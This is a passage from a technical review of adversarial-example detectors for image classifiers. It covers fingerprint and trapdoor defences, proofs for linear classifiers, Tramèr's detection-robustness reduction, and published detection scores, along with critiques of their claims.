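The second addition is to plant several trapdoors for each class. This is meant to make evasion harder, since a change that avoids one signature may match another. An attacker who estimates signatures from adversarial examples must also sort the examples by trapdoor first, because an average over all of them may not match any signature. Shan and colleagues suspect that extra trapdoors also remove some of the network's natural weak spots.

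Adding signatures also makes ordinary images more likely to resemble one. Four signatures with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent each could flag up to 20 per cent of ordinary images, so the owner would have to raise the thresholds and might miss more attacks. The benefit of either addition depends on what the attacker knows, and neither has made trapdoors as effective against attackers who know about them as they are against attackers who don't.

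### The two designs compared

Checking for trapdoors takes much less computation than checking fingerprints. The network already computes the activations when it classifies an image, so the detector only has to compare two lists of numbers.

| | Fingerprints | Trapdoors |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner embeds | Prescribed output changes around real images | Patterns that send any image to a chosen class |
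| What the detector checks | How the output changes when it perturbs the input | How closely the input's activations resemble a signature |
| When it flags an input | The match is too poor | The match is too close |
| What must stay secret | The exact perturbations, and the output changes if they are random | The patterns, the signatures and any random choice of neurons |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | About the same | Up to 1.04 points lower |
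| Extra training | Several perturbed copies of every image (30 on CIFAR-10) | Added patterned images and up to 50 per cent more passes through the data |
| Network runs per input | One plus the number of perturbations (31 on CIFAR-10) | One |

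## Proof for linear classifiers: which inputs fingerprints accept and reject

For a linear classifier with two classes, a few lines of algebra give every input that a fingerprint detector accepts. Dathathri and colleagues published the result in 2018 as a theorem about support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers trained to maximize the margin between two classes. The accepted inputs fill two parallel slabs, one on each side of the decision boundary, and the detector rejects everything between or beyond them.

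### Signed distance

A linear classifier for a negative and a positive class computes

f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b

and returns the sign of f(x). Here w is a list of weights, ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of all pixel values multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant offset. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a hyperplane: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. The signed distance of an input is

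d(x) = (⟨w, x⟩ + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. Its size is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary, and its sign gives the predicted class.

The theorem assumes that the data are separable, meaning that all negative examples lie on the negative side of the boundary and all positive examples on the positive side. Let m₋ and M₋ be the smallest and largest distances of the negative examples from the boundary, and m₊ and M₊ those of the positive examples.

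Suppose the negatives lie at distances of 1 to 4 from the boundary and the positives at distances of 2 to 5, so their signed distances run from −4 to −1 and from 2 to 5. An SVM would shift this boundary by 0.5 to put the nearest example of each class 1.5 away, but the theorem holds for any separating hyperplane.

### The four fingerprints

In the linear case the detector looks only at the predicted class, so the response to a perturbation is

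F(x, Δx) = sign f(x + Δx) − sign f(x).

The change in the classifier's output is 0 if the class stays the same, +2 if it goes from negative to positive and −2 if it goes from positive to negative. The threshold is zero, so only an exact match counts. All four perturbations point along ŵ = w/‖w‖, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

| Perturbation | Class | Prescribed response | Shift in the example |
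|---|---|---|---|
| Δx₁ = m₋ŵ | Negative | 0 | +1 |
| Δx₂ = M₋ŵ | Negative | +2 | +4 |
| Δx₃ = −M₊ŵ | Positive | −2 | −5 |
| Δx₄ = −m₊ŵ | Positive | 0 | −2 |

Every real negative lies 1 to 4 away from the boundary, so a push of 1 should not carry a negative across, but a push of 4 should. The same reasoning gives the pushes of 2 and 5 for positives.

The owner can train the classifier as usual, without training it for the prescribed responses, then measure the four distances and choose perturbations that produce those responses.

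### The proof

Adding tŵ to an input raises its signed distance by t, because ⟨w, ŵ⟩ = ‖w‖. Let x′ be any input with signed distance d, and assume for now that no push lands exactly on the boundary.

If d is negative, Δx₁ moves the input to d + m₋. The class stays the same, as prescribed, only if d < −m₋. Δx₂ moves the input to d + M₋, and the class changes, as prescribed, only if d > −M₋. The input therefore matches both negative fingerprints if and only if −M₋ < d < −m₋.

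If d is positive, Δx₃ moves the input to d − M₊, which changes the class only if d < M₊. Δx₄ moves it to d − m₊, which leaves the class unchanged only if d > m₊. The input matches both positive fingerprints exactly when m₊ < d < M₊.

An input that fails the fingerprints for its own side of the decision boundary cannot pass those for the other side. Δx₃ pushes a negative input deeper into the negative side, so the response is 0 instead of the prescribed −2. Likewise, Δx₂ gives 0 for a positive input instead of +2. If an input matches the fingerprints of a class, that class is therefore always the predicted one, which is not guaranteed in a deep network.

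| Signed distance | Short push | Long push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | To −3.5, correct | To −0.5, should have crossed | Reject |
| −1.5 | To −0.5, correct | To 2.5, correct | Accept |
| −0.5 | To 0.5, should not have crossed | To 3.5, correct | Reject |
| 1 | To −1, should not have crossed | To −4, correct | Reject |
| 2.5 | To 0.5, correct | To −2.5, correct | Accept |
| 5.5 | To 3.5, correct | To 0.5, should have crossed | Reject |

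So in the example, the detector accepts x′ when d(x′) is between −4 and −1 or between 2 and 5. It could get the same result by computing d(x′) directly, without perturbing anything.

Researchers had already used slabs to limit what a linear classifier accepts. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, pointed out that an SVM assigns half the space to a class, including points far from any training example. They added a second plane parallel to the boundary to limit how far the class's region extends. *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* (2016) presents a method that learns both planes around a single class.

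### Edges, offset and optimality

The examples that define the edges of the slabs are exceptions to the theorem. Δx₁ moves a negative at −1 onto the boundary, and Δx₂ does the same to a negative at −4. If the classifier counts f(x) = 0 as positive, the detector accepts examples at −4 and 2 but rejects those at −1 and 5. If the classifier counts it as negative, the detector does the reverse. Either way, the detector rejects at least two real examples. The owner can avoid this by making the short pushes slightly shorter and the long ones slightly longer.

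The distances must include the offset b, but both versions of the paper define them as the smallest and largest values of |⟨x, ŵ⟩|, which is the distance from x to the hyperplane through the origin parallel to the decision boundary. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and b = −10. The example's negatives then have values of ⟨x, ŵ⟩ from 6 to 9, and its positives from 12 to 15. Fingerprints with these lengths would accept signed distances from −9 to −6 and from 12 to 15, so the detector would reject every real example. In the 2019 version, Dathathri and colleagues include b when they describe the rejected regions, so they seem to have left it out of the distances by mistake.

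In 2018, they also claimed that the four lengths are optimal because they minimise the set of inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. This is true, apart from the edges, provided the detector must still accept the real examples. Otherwise the owner could reject everything. Another fingerprint might push negatives towards the boundary by some length t. If it prescribes no change of class, t can be at most m₋, or the nearest negatives would fail. If it prescribes a change, t must be at least M₋, or the farthest would fail. For any length in between, some negatives cross and others do not, so either prescription would reject some of them. Extra fingerprints therefore cannot narrow a slab, or cut a hole in it where there are no data.

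### How much further the attacker has to move

A negative example that starts at −1.5 and moves straight towards the boundary leaves the negative slab after a distance of 0.5. The detector then starts rejecting it, even though the classifier still labels it correctly. After it has moved just over 1.5, the classifier labels it positive, so it is now an adversarial example. The detector keeps rejecting it until it has moved 3.5 and reached the positive slab at 2.

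Dathathri and colleagues describe the rejected regions but don't convert them into a perturbation budget, which is simple to do. The shortest path from a real example to the opposite slab runs between the inner edges, from −1 to 2 or back. An attacker must therefore move an example at least m₋ + m₊ to cross undetected. This is the gap between the classes, which is 3 here. Without fingerprints, the nearest negative example is robust only to perturbations up to 1, and the nearest positive up to 2. If the boundary lay midway, both would be robust up to 1.5, and detection would double this to 3, the same factor of two that Tramèr found between classification and detection in general.

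The table shows what happens with larger budgets if the examples of each class are spread evenly over their range.

| L2 budget | Negatives an attacker can get misclassified | Positives an attacker can get misclassified | Share of either class misclassified and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
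| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The protection is complete up to an L2 budget of 3, then decreases until there is none at 6. A budget of 3 allows a change of 0.1 to every pixel of a 900-pixel image.

The owner can resist larger budgets by narrowing the slabs, but the detector then rejects real examples. Moving the inner edges to −1.5 and 2.5 raises the smallest undetected crossing to 3.5 and makes the detector reject one real example in six. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness no matter which algorithm selects the inputs on which the classifier abstains.

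New images can also fall outside the slabs. The detector would flag a genuine negative at −0.5, although the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose the owner measures the distances of k negative images that were not in the training data and sets the slab to run from the nearest to the farthest. The next negative is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by distance, so it has a 2/(k + 1) chance of falling outside the slab, or 0.2 per cent for 999 images.

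### Moving sideways and landing in the other slab

Moving an input parallel to the boundary does not change its signed distance, so the detector cannot detect the move. Someone could move an image in the positive slab this way until it no longer resembled anything in the data, and the detector would still accept it. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, make the same objection to Scheirer and colleagues' slab, which is smaller than half the space but still infinite.

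Moving an input parallel to the boundary doesn't change its predicted class, so the prediction becomes wrong only if the true class changes along the way. Otherwise, the attacker has to cross into the opposite slab to fool both the classifier and the detector. A negative example that moves straight across from −1.5 to 2 keeps its position along the boundary, so it may land far from any real positive. Dathathri and colleagues therefore suggest also checking the distance to the nearest training example.

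Let a point's first coordinate be its signed distance from the boundary and its second be its position along the boundary. A negative training example lies at (−1.5, 0), and the nearest positive lies at (2, 10). The attacker moves the negative to (2, 0), which is inside the positive slab but 10 away from the real positive. If the detector also requires a positive to be within 2 of a real one, the closest point that passes both checks is (2, 8), and the attacker must move the example √(3.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.7 instead of 3.5.

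For this check, the 2018 version of the paper uses the nearest example of either class, while the 2019 version uses the nearest example of the class that the attacker is imitating. The difference doesn't matter for a radius below 3, because every point in the positive slab is at least 3 away from every negative example. But with a radius of 4, the 2018 rule would accept the altered input at (2, 0), because that input is only 3.5 away from the negative example it came from.

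Dathathri and colleagues concede that searching for the nearest example could take a lot of computation. Choosing the radius may be harder. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples are dense enough. But *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows that when data vary in far fewer ways than their dimensions allow, as real images do, small balls around a realistic number of training examples cover almost none of the data's immediate surroundings. A small radius may therefore reject many new images with a little ordinary noise, while a larger one gives the attacker more room to alter an input.

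A similar rule has a guarantee, but against a different attacker. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study a classifier that returns the class of the nearest training example if that example is within distance τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". They measure distances between features, the activations in the layer before the output. Their attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a random line. To come within τ of an example at distance D, the line has to hit a small patch on a sphere of radius D. In n dimensions, the probability of this is at most about (Cτ/D)ⁿ⁻¹ for some constant C, which is tiny if τ is small enough compared with D. The attacker in the slab example chooses the direction, so this guarantee does not apply there.

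### Data that no hyperplane separates

Real classes usually overlap, so a linear classifier gets some real examples wrong. Dathathri and colleagues write that exact matching would flag these examples as fake, but it flags only those outside the slabs. A negative example at +0.5 lies between the slabs, so the detector flags it. A negative example at +3 matches the positive fingerprints, so the detector accepts it along with the classifier's wrong answer.

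Misclassified examples can also let attacks go undetected. The definition of the smallest distance ignores the sign, so the negative at +0.5 would reduce m₋ from 1 to 0.5. The inner edge of the negative slab would move to −0.5, and a positive at 2 could then cross undetected by moving 2.5. The owner can prevent this by measuring the smallest distance only over correctly classified examples. Dathathri and colleagues report that approximate matching and nonlinear models make this problem less severe in practice, but they leave the theory to future work.

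Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, prove a result that does not need separable data. Their classifier abstains on any input within a distance γ of the boundary, which corresponds to the inner edges of the slabs. Let G(t) be the share of real examples whose distance from the boundary is less than t, with distances on the wrong side counted as negative. The classifier misclassifies or abstains on a share G(γ) of real examples. An attacker with budget ε can cause undetected errors on at most a share G(ε − γ), because the input has to end at least γ beyond the boundary and so must start less than ε − γ from it.

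With γ = 1 and a budget of 2, both shares are G(1). In the running example G(1) is zero, so this rule gives full protection up to a budget of 2 without rejecting real examples. The fingerprints give full protection up to 3 because they allow a wider margin on the positive side, whereas a single γ is limited by the nearest negatives.

### Extending the theorem to features

Dathathri and colleagues propose extending the theorem to models that compute features φ(x) and then classify them linearly, giving the output ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b. The last layer of a two-class neural network works like this, since the difference between its two logits is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. If the features are separable, the proof still holds with all distances measured between features.

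However, the detector perturbs pixels, and in a nonlinear model the pixel change that shifts the features' signed distance by exactly 1 differs from image to image. The detector could add the shift to the features directly, but that again amounts to checking whether the classifier's score falls in one of two ranges.

A wide gap between features also guarantees little about pixels. If the network can magnify a small pixel change 100 times in the features, a gap of 3 only ensures that the attacker has to change the pixels by at least 0.03. Balcan and colleagues let their attacker move the features any distance because small changes to an image can change its features so much.

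Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the extended analysis may hold only in a small region of the input space and may need more complex fingerprints. In his talk at the end of 2018, Zheng still listed guarantees for nonlinear models and for attacks with a limited budget as future work. The gap between the slabs gives a budget guarantee, but only for linear classifiers on separable data.

### What secrecy adds

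The four fingerprints follow from the hyperplane and the data, so anyone who has both can compute them as the owner did. Dathathri and colleagues conjecture that reverse-engineering fingerprints is exponentially hard for models in general, but for this linear classifier it takes only four measurements.

Even an attacker who knows the weights, the data and the fingerprints cannot reach the opposite slab with a change smaller than 3, so the protection up to that size does not depend on secrecy.

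Beyond 3, secrecy could slow down an attacker who has the weights but not the data, though not by much. One genuine positive image is enough for an attack. The attacker computes its signed distance, say 3, and moves the negative from −1.5 to 3. The detector depends only on signed distance, so it accepts both the genuine image and the altered one. The move covers a distance of 4.5, only 1 more than if the attacker had known where the slab began.

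An attacker who can submit inputs and see whether the detector rejects them can avoid most of that penalty. The inner edge must lie between 0 and 3, and each query can halve the interval, so nine queries locate it to within 0.01.

Random perturbations act as the secret key in a deep network, but they cannot do so for a linear classifier, which responds only to a perturbation's component along ŵ. All perturbations with the same component are therefore equivalent as tests. The owner could instead choose the slabs' inner edges at random, but moving them away from the boundary rejects real examples, and moving them towards it lets the attacker get from one slab to the other with a smaller change to the input.

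## Proofs and hardness arguments beyond linear classifiers

The slab theorem works because a linear classifier's decision depends on a single number, the signed distance. Deep networks have no such number, so arguments about them must be more general. Shan and colleagues prove two theorems about trapdoors, Dathathri and colleagues argue that there are too many possible fingerprints to guess, and Tramèr proves a theorem about detectors of any design. None of these arguments rules out an adversarial example that evades a fingerprint or trapdoor detector.

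### The trapdoor theorems

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor Δ for the class yₜ effective, with error μ, if adding it to an image of another class makes the network return yₜ with probability at least 1 − μ. A trained network always returns the same class for the same image, so this probability must be the share of such images on which the trapdoor works. With μ = 0.01, that share is at least 99 per cent.

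The first theorem concerns an attacker who changes x into A(x). If the activations of A(x) have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the patterned image x + Δ, the network classifies A(x) as yₜ with probability at least 1 − μ, which is the same effect the trapdoor has.

The second theorem covers an attacker whose images differ from the owner's. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the owner planted the trapdoor using daytime photographs of road signs, and 10 per cent of the attacker's photographs show signs at night. If both sets of daytime photographs come from the same distribution, the distance is 0.1. For a distance of at most ρ, the theorem lowers the guaranteed success rate to 1 − (μ + ρ), or 89 per cent in this example, because the trapdoor could fail on every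 night photograph.

An owner would have to assume a value for ρ, because estimating this distance for real photographs would take an impractical number of them. Comparing the two collections directly doesn't help, because if they have no image in common, the distance between them is 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee.

The proof treats activations as almost equal if their cosine similarity is near 1, but it doesn't specify how near. For example, a network might output "dog" if the first of two neurons is more active and "cat" if the second is. It would classify a patterned image with activations (5, 4.5) as a dog and an altered image with activations (4.5, 5) as a cat, although their cosine similarity is 0.99. This gap in the proof is easy to repair by using ordinary distance and requiring a wide enough margin between the logits. If the last layer is linear, a small change in the activations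 can change the logits only slightly, so with that margin the class stays the same.

Detection needs the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues present this as proven in their abstract but later concede that it rests on experiments. With six standard attacks, at least 94 per cent of adversarial examples followed the trapdoors. The proof in their appendix assumes that a working trapdoor makes the direction towards the patterned image the main gradient for reaching yₜ. A network that responds only to an almost complete pattern is a counterexample to this assumption.

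The converse cannot hold for every input that the network classifies as a dog. Real photographs of dogs must produce activations that differ from the signature, or the detector would flag them all. Some activations therefore lead to the answer "dog" without an alarm, and an attacker may be able to produce them from a photograph of a cat within the perturbation budget. A proof that rules this out would have to limit what small pixel changes can do to the activations, which is hard for the same reason that robust classification is. Carlini's attacks on trapdoors search for such activations, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks weaken the defence.

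Shan and colleagues also infer from the second theorem that planting the trapdoor with more varied images makes attacks more likely to fall into it. But the theorem only implies that the pattern will work on more of the attacker's images, not that attacks are more likely to find it.

### How hard the fingerprints are to guess

In 2018 Dathathri and colleagues considered a simplified case in which an attacker knows the weights and everything about the fingerprints except the output changes, whose entries are all +1 or −1. They counted on the order of 2^(NK) possible sign patterns for N perturbations and K classes. With N = 30 and K = 10, this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They conjectured that recovering the fingerprints is exponentially hard for models in general, and left the proof to future work. In the 2019 version, they dropped the conjecture and wrote only that a brute-force search can be combinatorially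 hard.

The tested networks had far fewer sign patterns. In the main tests the output changes were public, so there were no signs to guess. The 2018 variant with random signs had only one sign per perturbation, so 30 perturbations give 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, which a computer can easily list.

An attacker in the simplified case would not need to guess among the 2³⁰⁰ patterns, because each sign can be found separately. Training makes the network respond to each perturbation roughly as prescribed around real images. The attacker can take a real photograph, run the network on it and on its 30 perturbed copies, and read the signs from the changes in the output. This takes 31 runs per class, plus runs on a few more photographs to average out errors.

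The attacker cannot run this test if the perturbations are secret too. For CIFAR-10 the secret then includes 30 × 3,072 = 92,160 pixel values. But the weights still contain information about the perturbations, because training has made the network's output change unusually fast in those 30 directions. Dathathri and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much an attacker could learn from the weights. Fingerprinting also lacks a reduction, the kind of proof cryptographers usually use to support a security claim. A reduction shows that anyone who broke the system could also solve a problem widely believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers.

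The attacker also doesn't have to recover the fingerprints, because one misclassified image that the detector accepts is enough. How many such images exist depends on the network and the threshold. A threshold loose enough to accept every image would provide no protection, even if there were 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), which describes a different detector based on random readouts of internal activations, makes the related point that if a detector has a single fixed readout, an attacker can try inputs offline until one goes undetected.

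Dathathri and colleagues argued in 2018 that a strict threshold leaves so few acceptable inputs that a random attack would probably fail. In 2019, they sampled more than a billion random points and found no adversarial example with a small fingerprint loss.

But real attacks do not search at random. FGSM used the gradient to fool the toy classifier of sevens and ones in one step, moving each of 100 pixels by 0.03 in the right direction. If the attacker chose each direction by coin flip, the chance of success would be about 1 in 770 billion, and a billion attempts would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding an adversarial example.

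The 2018 paper also points out that the attacker's optimisation problem is difficult because the set of accepted inputs is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs may pass through rejected ones. But attacking an undefended deep network is also a non-convex problem, and gradient methods usually succeed at it. Dathathri and colleagues later fooled their own detector with an attack that uses the exact fingerprints, though it needed a lot of computation. Undetected adversarial examples therefore exist, and keeping the fingerprints secret can at best make them hard to find.

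### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the original image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. He uses such a detector to construct a classifier that never abstains and is robust at ε/2.

The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's class. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for an accepted image within ε/2 of the input and returns that image's class. If there is none, it picks a class at random.

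Suppose an attacker moves a natural image x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The search always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within ε of x, so the answer is right whichever image the search finds. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

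A simple check uses the linear classifier with its boundary midway between two classes 3 apart, which is robust up to 1.5 alone and up to 3 with rejection. With the boundary at 0, the nearest examples lie at −1.5 and 1.5. If an attacker moves a negative from −1.5 to −0.1, the detector rejects it, and the search covers the range from −1.6 to 1.4. The only accepted images in that range are negatives between −1.6 and −1.5, so the new classifier correctly returns "negative". It is robust up to 1.5, like the original classifier without rejection.

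The construction improves the classifier if the boundary is off-centre, as in the earlier example with the nearest examples at −1 and 2. If an attacker moves a negative from −1 to 0.4, the original classifier gets it wrong. The detector rejects this input, and the search from −1.1 to 1.9 finds only negatives. The construction in effect moves the boundary to the midpoint, 0.5.

For a deep network, searching every image within ε/2 is intractable, so the construction does not give a practical classifier. However, it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. He concludes that a claim of robust detection at ε should surprise us as much as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches under their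 usual measure, the number of adjacent pixels changed.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, though inefficient. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. For example, Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255 and a detector with 37 per cent at 8/255.

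### What near-perfect detection would imply

Tramèr applies the theorem to published results by subtracting three rates from 1: the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. If the tested attacks are the worst possible, the result is a lower bound on the share of images for which the detector is robust. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, their published results implied classifiers far more robust than the best then available. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75 per cent robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30 per cent. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

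The 14 do not include fingerprints or trapdoors, but the same calculation applies to both. With a trapdoor for every class, the CIFAR-10 network of Shan and colleagues has an error rate of 13.1 per cent. They report catching at least 94 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and their PGD attack had a budget of 8/255. The lower bound is therefore

1 − (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.131) ≈ 76 per cent.

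The best classifier that Tramèr cites reaches about 79 per cent robust accuracy at half that budget, so the trapdoor result would not require a breakthrough, even if PGD were the strongest possible attack.

For fingerprints, Dathathri and colleagues report only the AUC. Tramèr left out detectors of this kind because he saw no way to get a useful bound from the AUC alone, but a very high AUC does provide one. Suppose the true-positive rate never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than J. The area under the curve is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. At the best threshold, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks therefore add up to at most

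√(2 × (1 − AUC)).

On CIFAR-10, the lowest AUC against FGSM and the two BIM variants was 99.91 per cent, which makes this sum at most 4.2 per cent. Subtracting the sum and the classifier's 15 per cent error rate from 100 per cent leaves about 81 per cent at a budget of 0.05. If no attack could do better than these three, there would be a classifier with 81 per cent robust accuracy at 0.025, or about 6.4/255. The best classifier Tramèr cites reached 79 per cent at 4/255, and its accuracy could not be higher at the larger budget. The detection scores would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, which Dathathri and colleagues do not claim. It is more likely that stronger attacks exist.

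The theorem does not cover attackers who lack the references. Tramèr calls a detector robust only if no undetected adversarial example exists within ε, whether or not anyone can find one. A detector with a secret key could fail this definition and still be useful if nobody can find the undetected examples without the key.

The construction fails for such a detector because it searches using the key. It may therefore find an undetected adversarial example that the attacker could not have found, and return the wrong class. High detection rates against partially informed attackers thus need not imply a robust classifier, but they hold only if the attacker cannot infer the references. Tramèr suggests looking for a similar theorem about defences that use randomness at test time.

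### A claim of provable detection

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) also uses a secret key but does not train it into the network. Its detector compares the activations inside an ordinary classifier with a second representation of the image, called prime quantization, which rounds each pixel to a prime number. For example, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for that pixel determines whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

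For each representation, the detector finds the image's K nearest neighbours in a reference set. It then compares the two groups of neighbours using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This pairs up points from the two groups so that the distances within one group agree as closely as possible with those within the other, and measures the remaining disagreement. An attack should move the activations towards another class but affect the rounded pixels differently, so the two neighbourhoods no longer match.

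Kaul and colleagues prove an upper bound on this disagreement for natural images and a lower bound for adversarial ones, each with high probability. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by a margin τ, and the detector estimates the disagreement to within τ/3, a suitable threshold separates natural from adversarial images without error. The result also covers the reverse case, in which natural images show more disagreement. If neither case applies, they define τ as zero, and the result guarantees nothing.

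The bounds assume that distances between natural images stay close to their typical values and that the attack moves the activations only by a limited amount on average. For the rounded pixels, they also assume that the attack leaves the set of nearest neighbours unchanged. The guarantee applies to a single threshold on the local disagreement, whereas the tested detector feeds six measurements into an SVM, three of them based on class-wide or dataset-wide reference points.

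Kaul and colleagues conclude that the margin grows with the square of the perturbation size. Their assumptions do not support this, because growth would require a minimum on how far an attack moves the activations, and they assume only a maximum. An attack that changes the class while barely moving the activations satisfies their assumption. In their appendix, the gap they can guarantee shrinks as the perturbation grows.

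A positive margin is also hard to achieve. Let U be the paper's upper limit on the distance, in activation space, from a natural image to its K-th nearest neighbour. The lower bound for an adversarial image depends on splitting its K neighbours into a near group and a far group, with a gap γ between their distances from the image. This lower bound is at most γ²/2, and the upper bound for natural images is at least 2U², so the margin can be positive only if γ is greater than 2U.

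By the triangle inequality, every reference image outside the near group is then more than 2U away from every image in it. Since the near group has fewer than K members, each member's K-th nearest neighbour must be more than 2U away. But the members are natural images, and the limit U should hold for nearly all natural images. The guarantee therefore covers only adversarial images whose closest neighbours are rare exceptions to that limit. The reverse case also fails under the paper's limits, because it requires the gap for a natural image to exceed 2U, and that gap can be at most U.

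The evidence for this detector is therefore experimental. It was at least 95 per cent accurate on 12 of 13 standard attacks, and 84 to 90 per cent accurate against adaptive attackers who knew its design but not the secret bits.

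## Experiments with attackers who ignore the detector

The first experiments on fingerprints and trapdoors, between 2018 and 2020, used standard attacks that target only the classifier. Such experiments can test whether the references separate ordinary attacks from clean images, which no proof guarantees for a deep network, but not how well a detector works against attacks designed to evade it.

Carlini and Wagner included static attackers in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even against them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two later regretted not making this clear and asked researchers to stop citing their paper to justify testing against static attackers.

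### Detection scores for fingerprints

Dathathri and colleagues drew 1,328 random test images from each dataset and discarded those the classifier got wrong. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier is 85 per cent accurate, this leaves about 1,130. They attacked each remaining image and computed the AUC over equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

They compared fingerprints with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The detector estimates how many dimensions the data have around an image from the distances to its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representations. The estimate tends to be higher for adversarial examples, and a simple classifier learns a threshold from attacked images. The table gives AUCs in per cent.

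| Attack | Fingerprints, MNIST | LID, MNIST | Fingerprints, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 99.68 | 99.96 | 82.38 |
| JSMA | 99.97 | 96.36 | 99.91 | 89.93 |
| BIM-a | 99.94 | 99.05 | 99.91 | 82.51 |
| BIM-b | 99.98 | 99.72 | 99.95 | 91.61 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.74 | 98.66 | 98.87 | 93.32 |

Dathathri and colleagues list these results under attackers who know the weights, but the attacks were static and made no use of the defence.

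The lowest score, 98.87 per cent, guarantees only that the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to at most 15 per cent at some threshold, by the bound used earlier for AUCs. The actual sum may be much smaller.

Fingerprints also detected attacks on larger photographs. On a subset of ImageNet with 20 classes, the AUC was 99.96 per cent against FGSM and 99.68 per cent against BIM-b. JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed too much computation to run on this subset. On CIFAR-10, Dathathri and colleagues also tried a Wasserstein attack, which measures a change by how far brightness has to move across the image. Fingerprints detected this attack with an AUC of 98.14 per cent.

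The Carlini-Wagner tests used a confidence setting of zero, so the attack could stop just past the decision boundary. These tests don't show whether the detector would catch high-confidence adversarial examples. The BIM-b scores suggest that it might, because BIM-b keeps changing the image after the classifier misclassifies it.

The attacked images used to test the detector may also not all have been adversarial. Dathathri and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but a table in their appendix shows that the classifier still labelled 11 per cent of the FGSM images and 13 per cent of the JSMA images correctly. If the detector had scored those FGSM images the same way as clean ones, the AUC could not have exceeded about 94 per cent. The reported AUC is higher, so either they left those images out, or the detector flagged altered images even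 when the classifier labelled them correctly. In the second case, it might also flag harmless changes such as compression.

### How much the choice of fingerprints matters

On MNIST, Dathathri and colleagues varied the size of the fingerprint perturbations, ε, from 0.03 to 0.3 and the number of perturbations, N, from about 4 to 14. On CIFAR-10 they varied ε from 0.0025 to 0.01 and N from 5 to 30. The AUC stayed above 90 per cent for most settings and generally rose with N.

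Raising ε by an order of magnitude lowered the AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack by roughly 4 to 8 points. Dathathri and colleagues do not consider this substantial, but a fall from 99 to 93 per cent would mean that the detector ranks a clean image as more suspicious than an attacked one in 7 per cent of pairs, up from 1 per cent.

The choice of random perturbations had little effect on detection. Across 32 random sets of fingerprints on CIFAR-10, some with different values of N, the average AUC for each attack was between 98 and 100 per cent, with a standard deviation below one point. These averages are a better guide to how well the method will work on a new network than the scores in the table, which come from the best combination of N and ε.

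Dathathri and colleagues also tested fingerprints with random signs, which a network cannot match exactly even around real images. The AUC was still above 95 per cent for every attack, without extensive tuning. The mismatch for adversarial examples must therefore have been clearly larger than the unavoidable mismatch caused by the random signs.

### Whether the comparison with LID is fair

On CIFAR-10, the average AUC for fingerprints was 11.77 points higher than for LID when LID was trained only on FGSM images. Fingerprint training uses no attacks. When LID was trained on the same attack it had to detect, the lead shrank to about 8 points, and LID did slightly better than fingerprints against the Carlini-Wagner attack, with an AUC of 98.94 per cent.

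However, the two methods were tested differently. Xingjun Ma, one of LID's inventors, supplied the baseline figures. Apart from two swapped values for BIM-a, the CIFAR-10 figures are identical to those in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). They were measured on a different network, with a test set containing equal numbers of normal, attacked and noisy images. The noise was as large as the attack's changes, and the detector was supposed to accept the noisy images.

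Dathathri and colleagues included no noisy images, so their detector had the easier task, which may explain part of its lead over LID. The omission matters more for fingerprints than for many detectors, because fingerprint training makes the network's output change steeply around each real image.

### Detection rates for trapdoors

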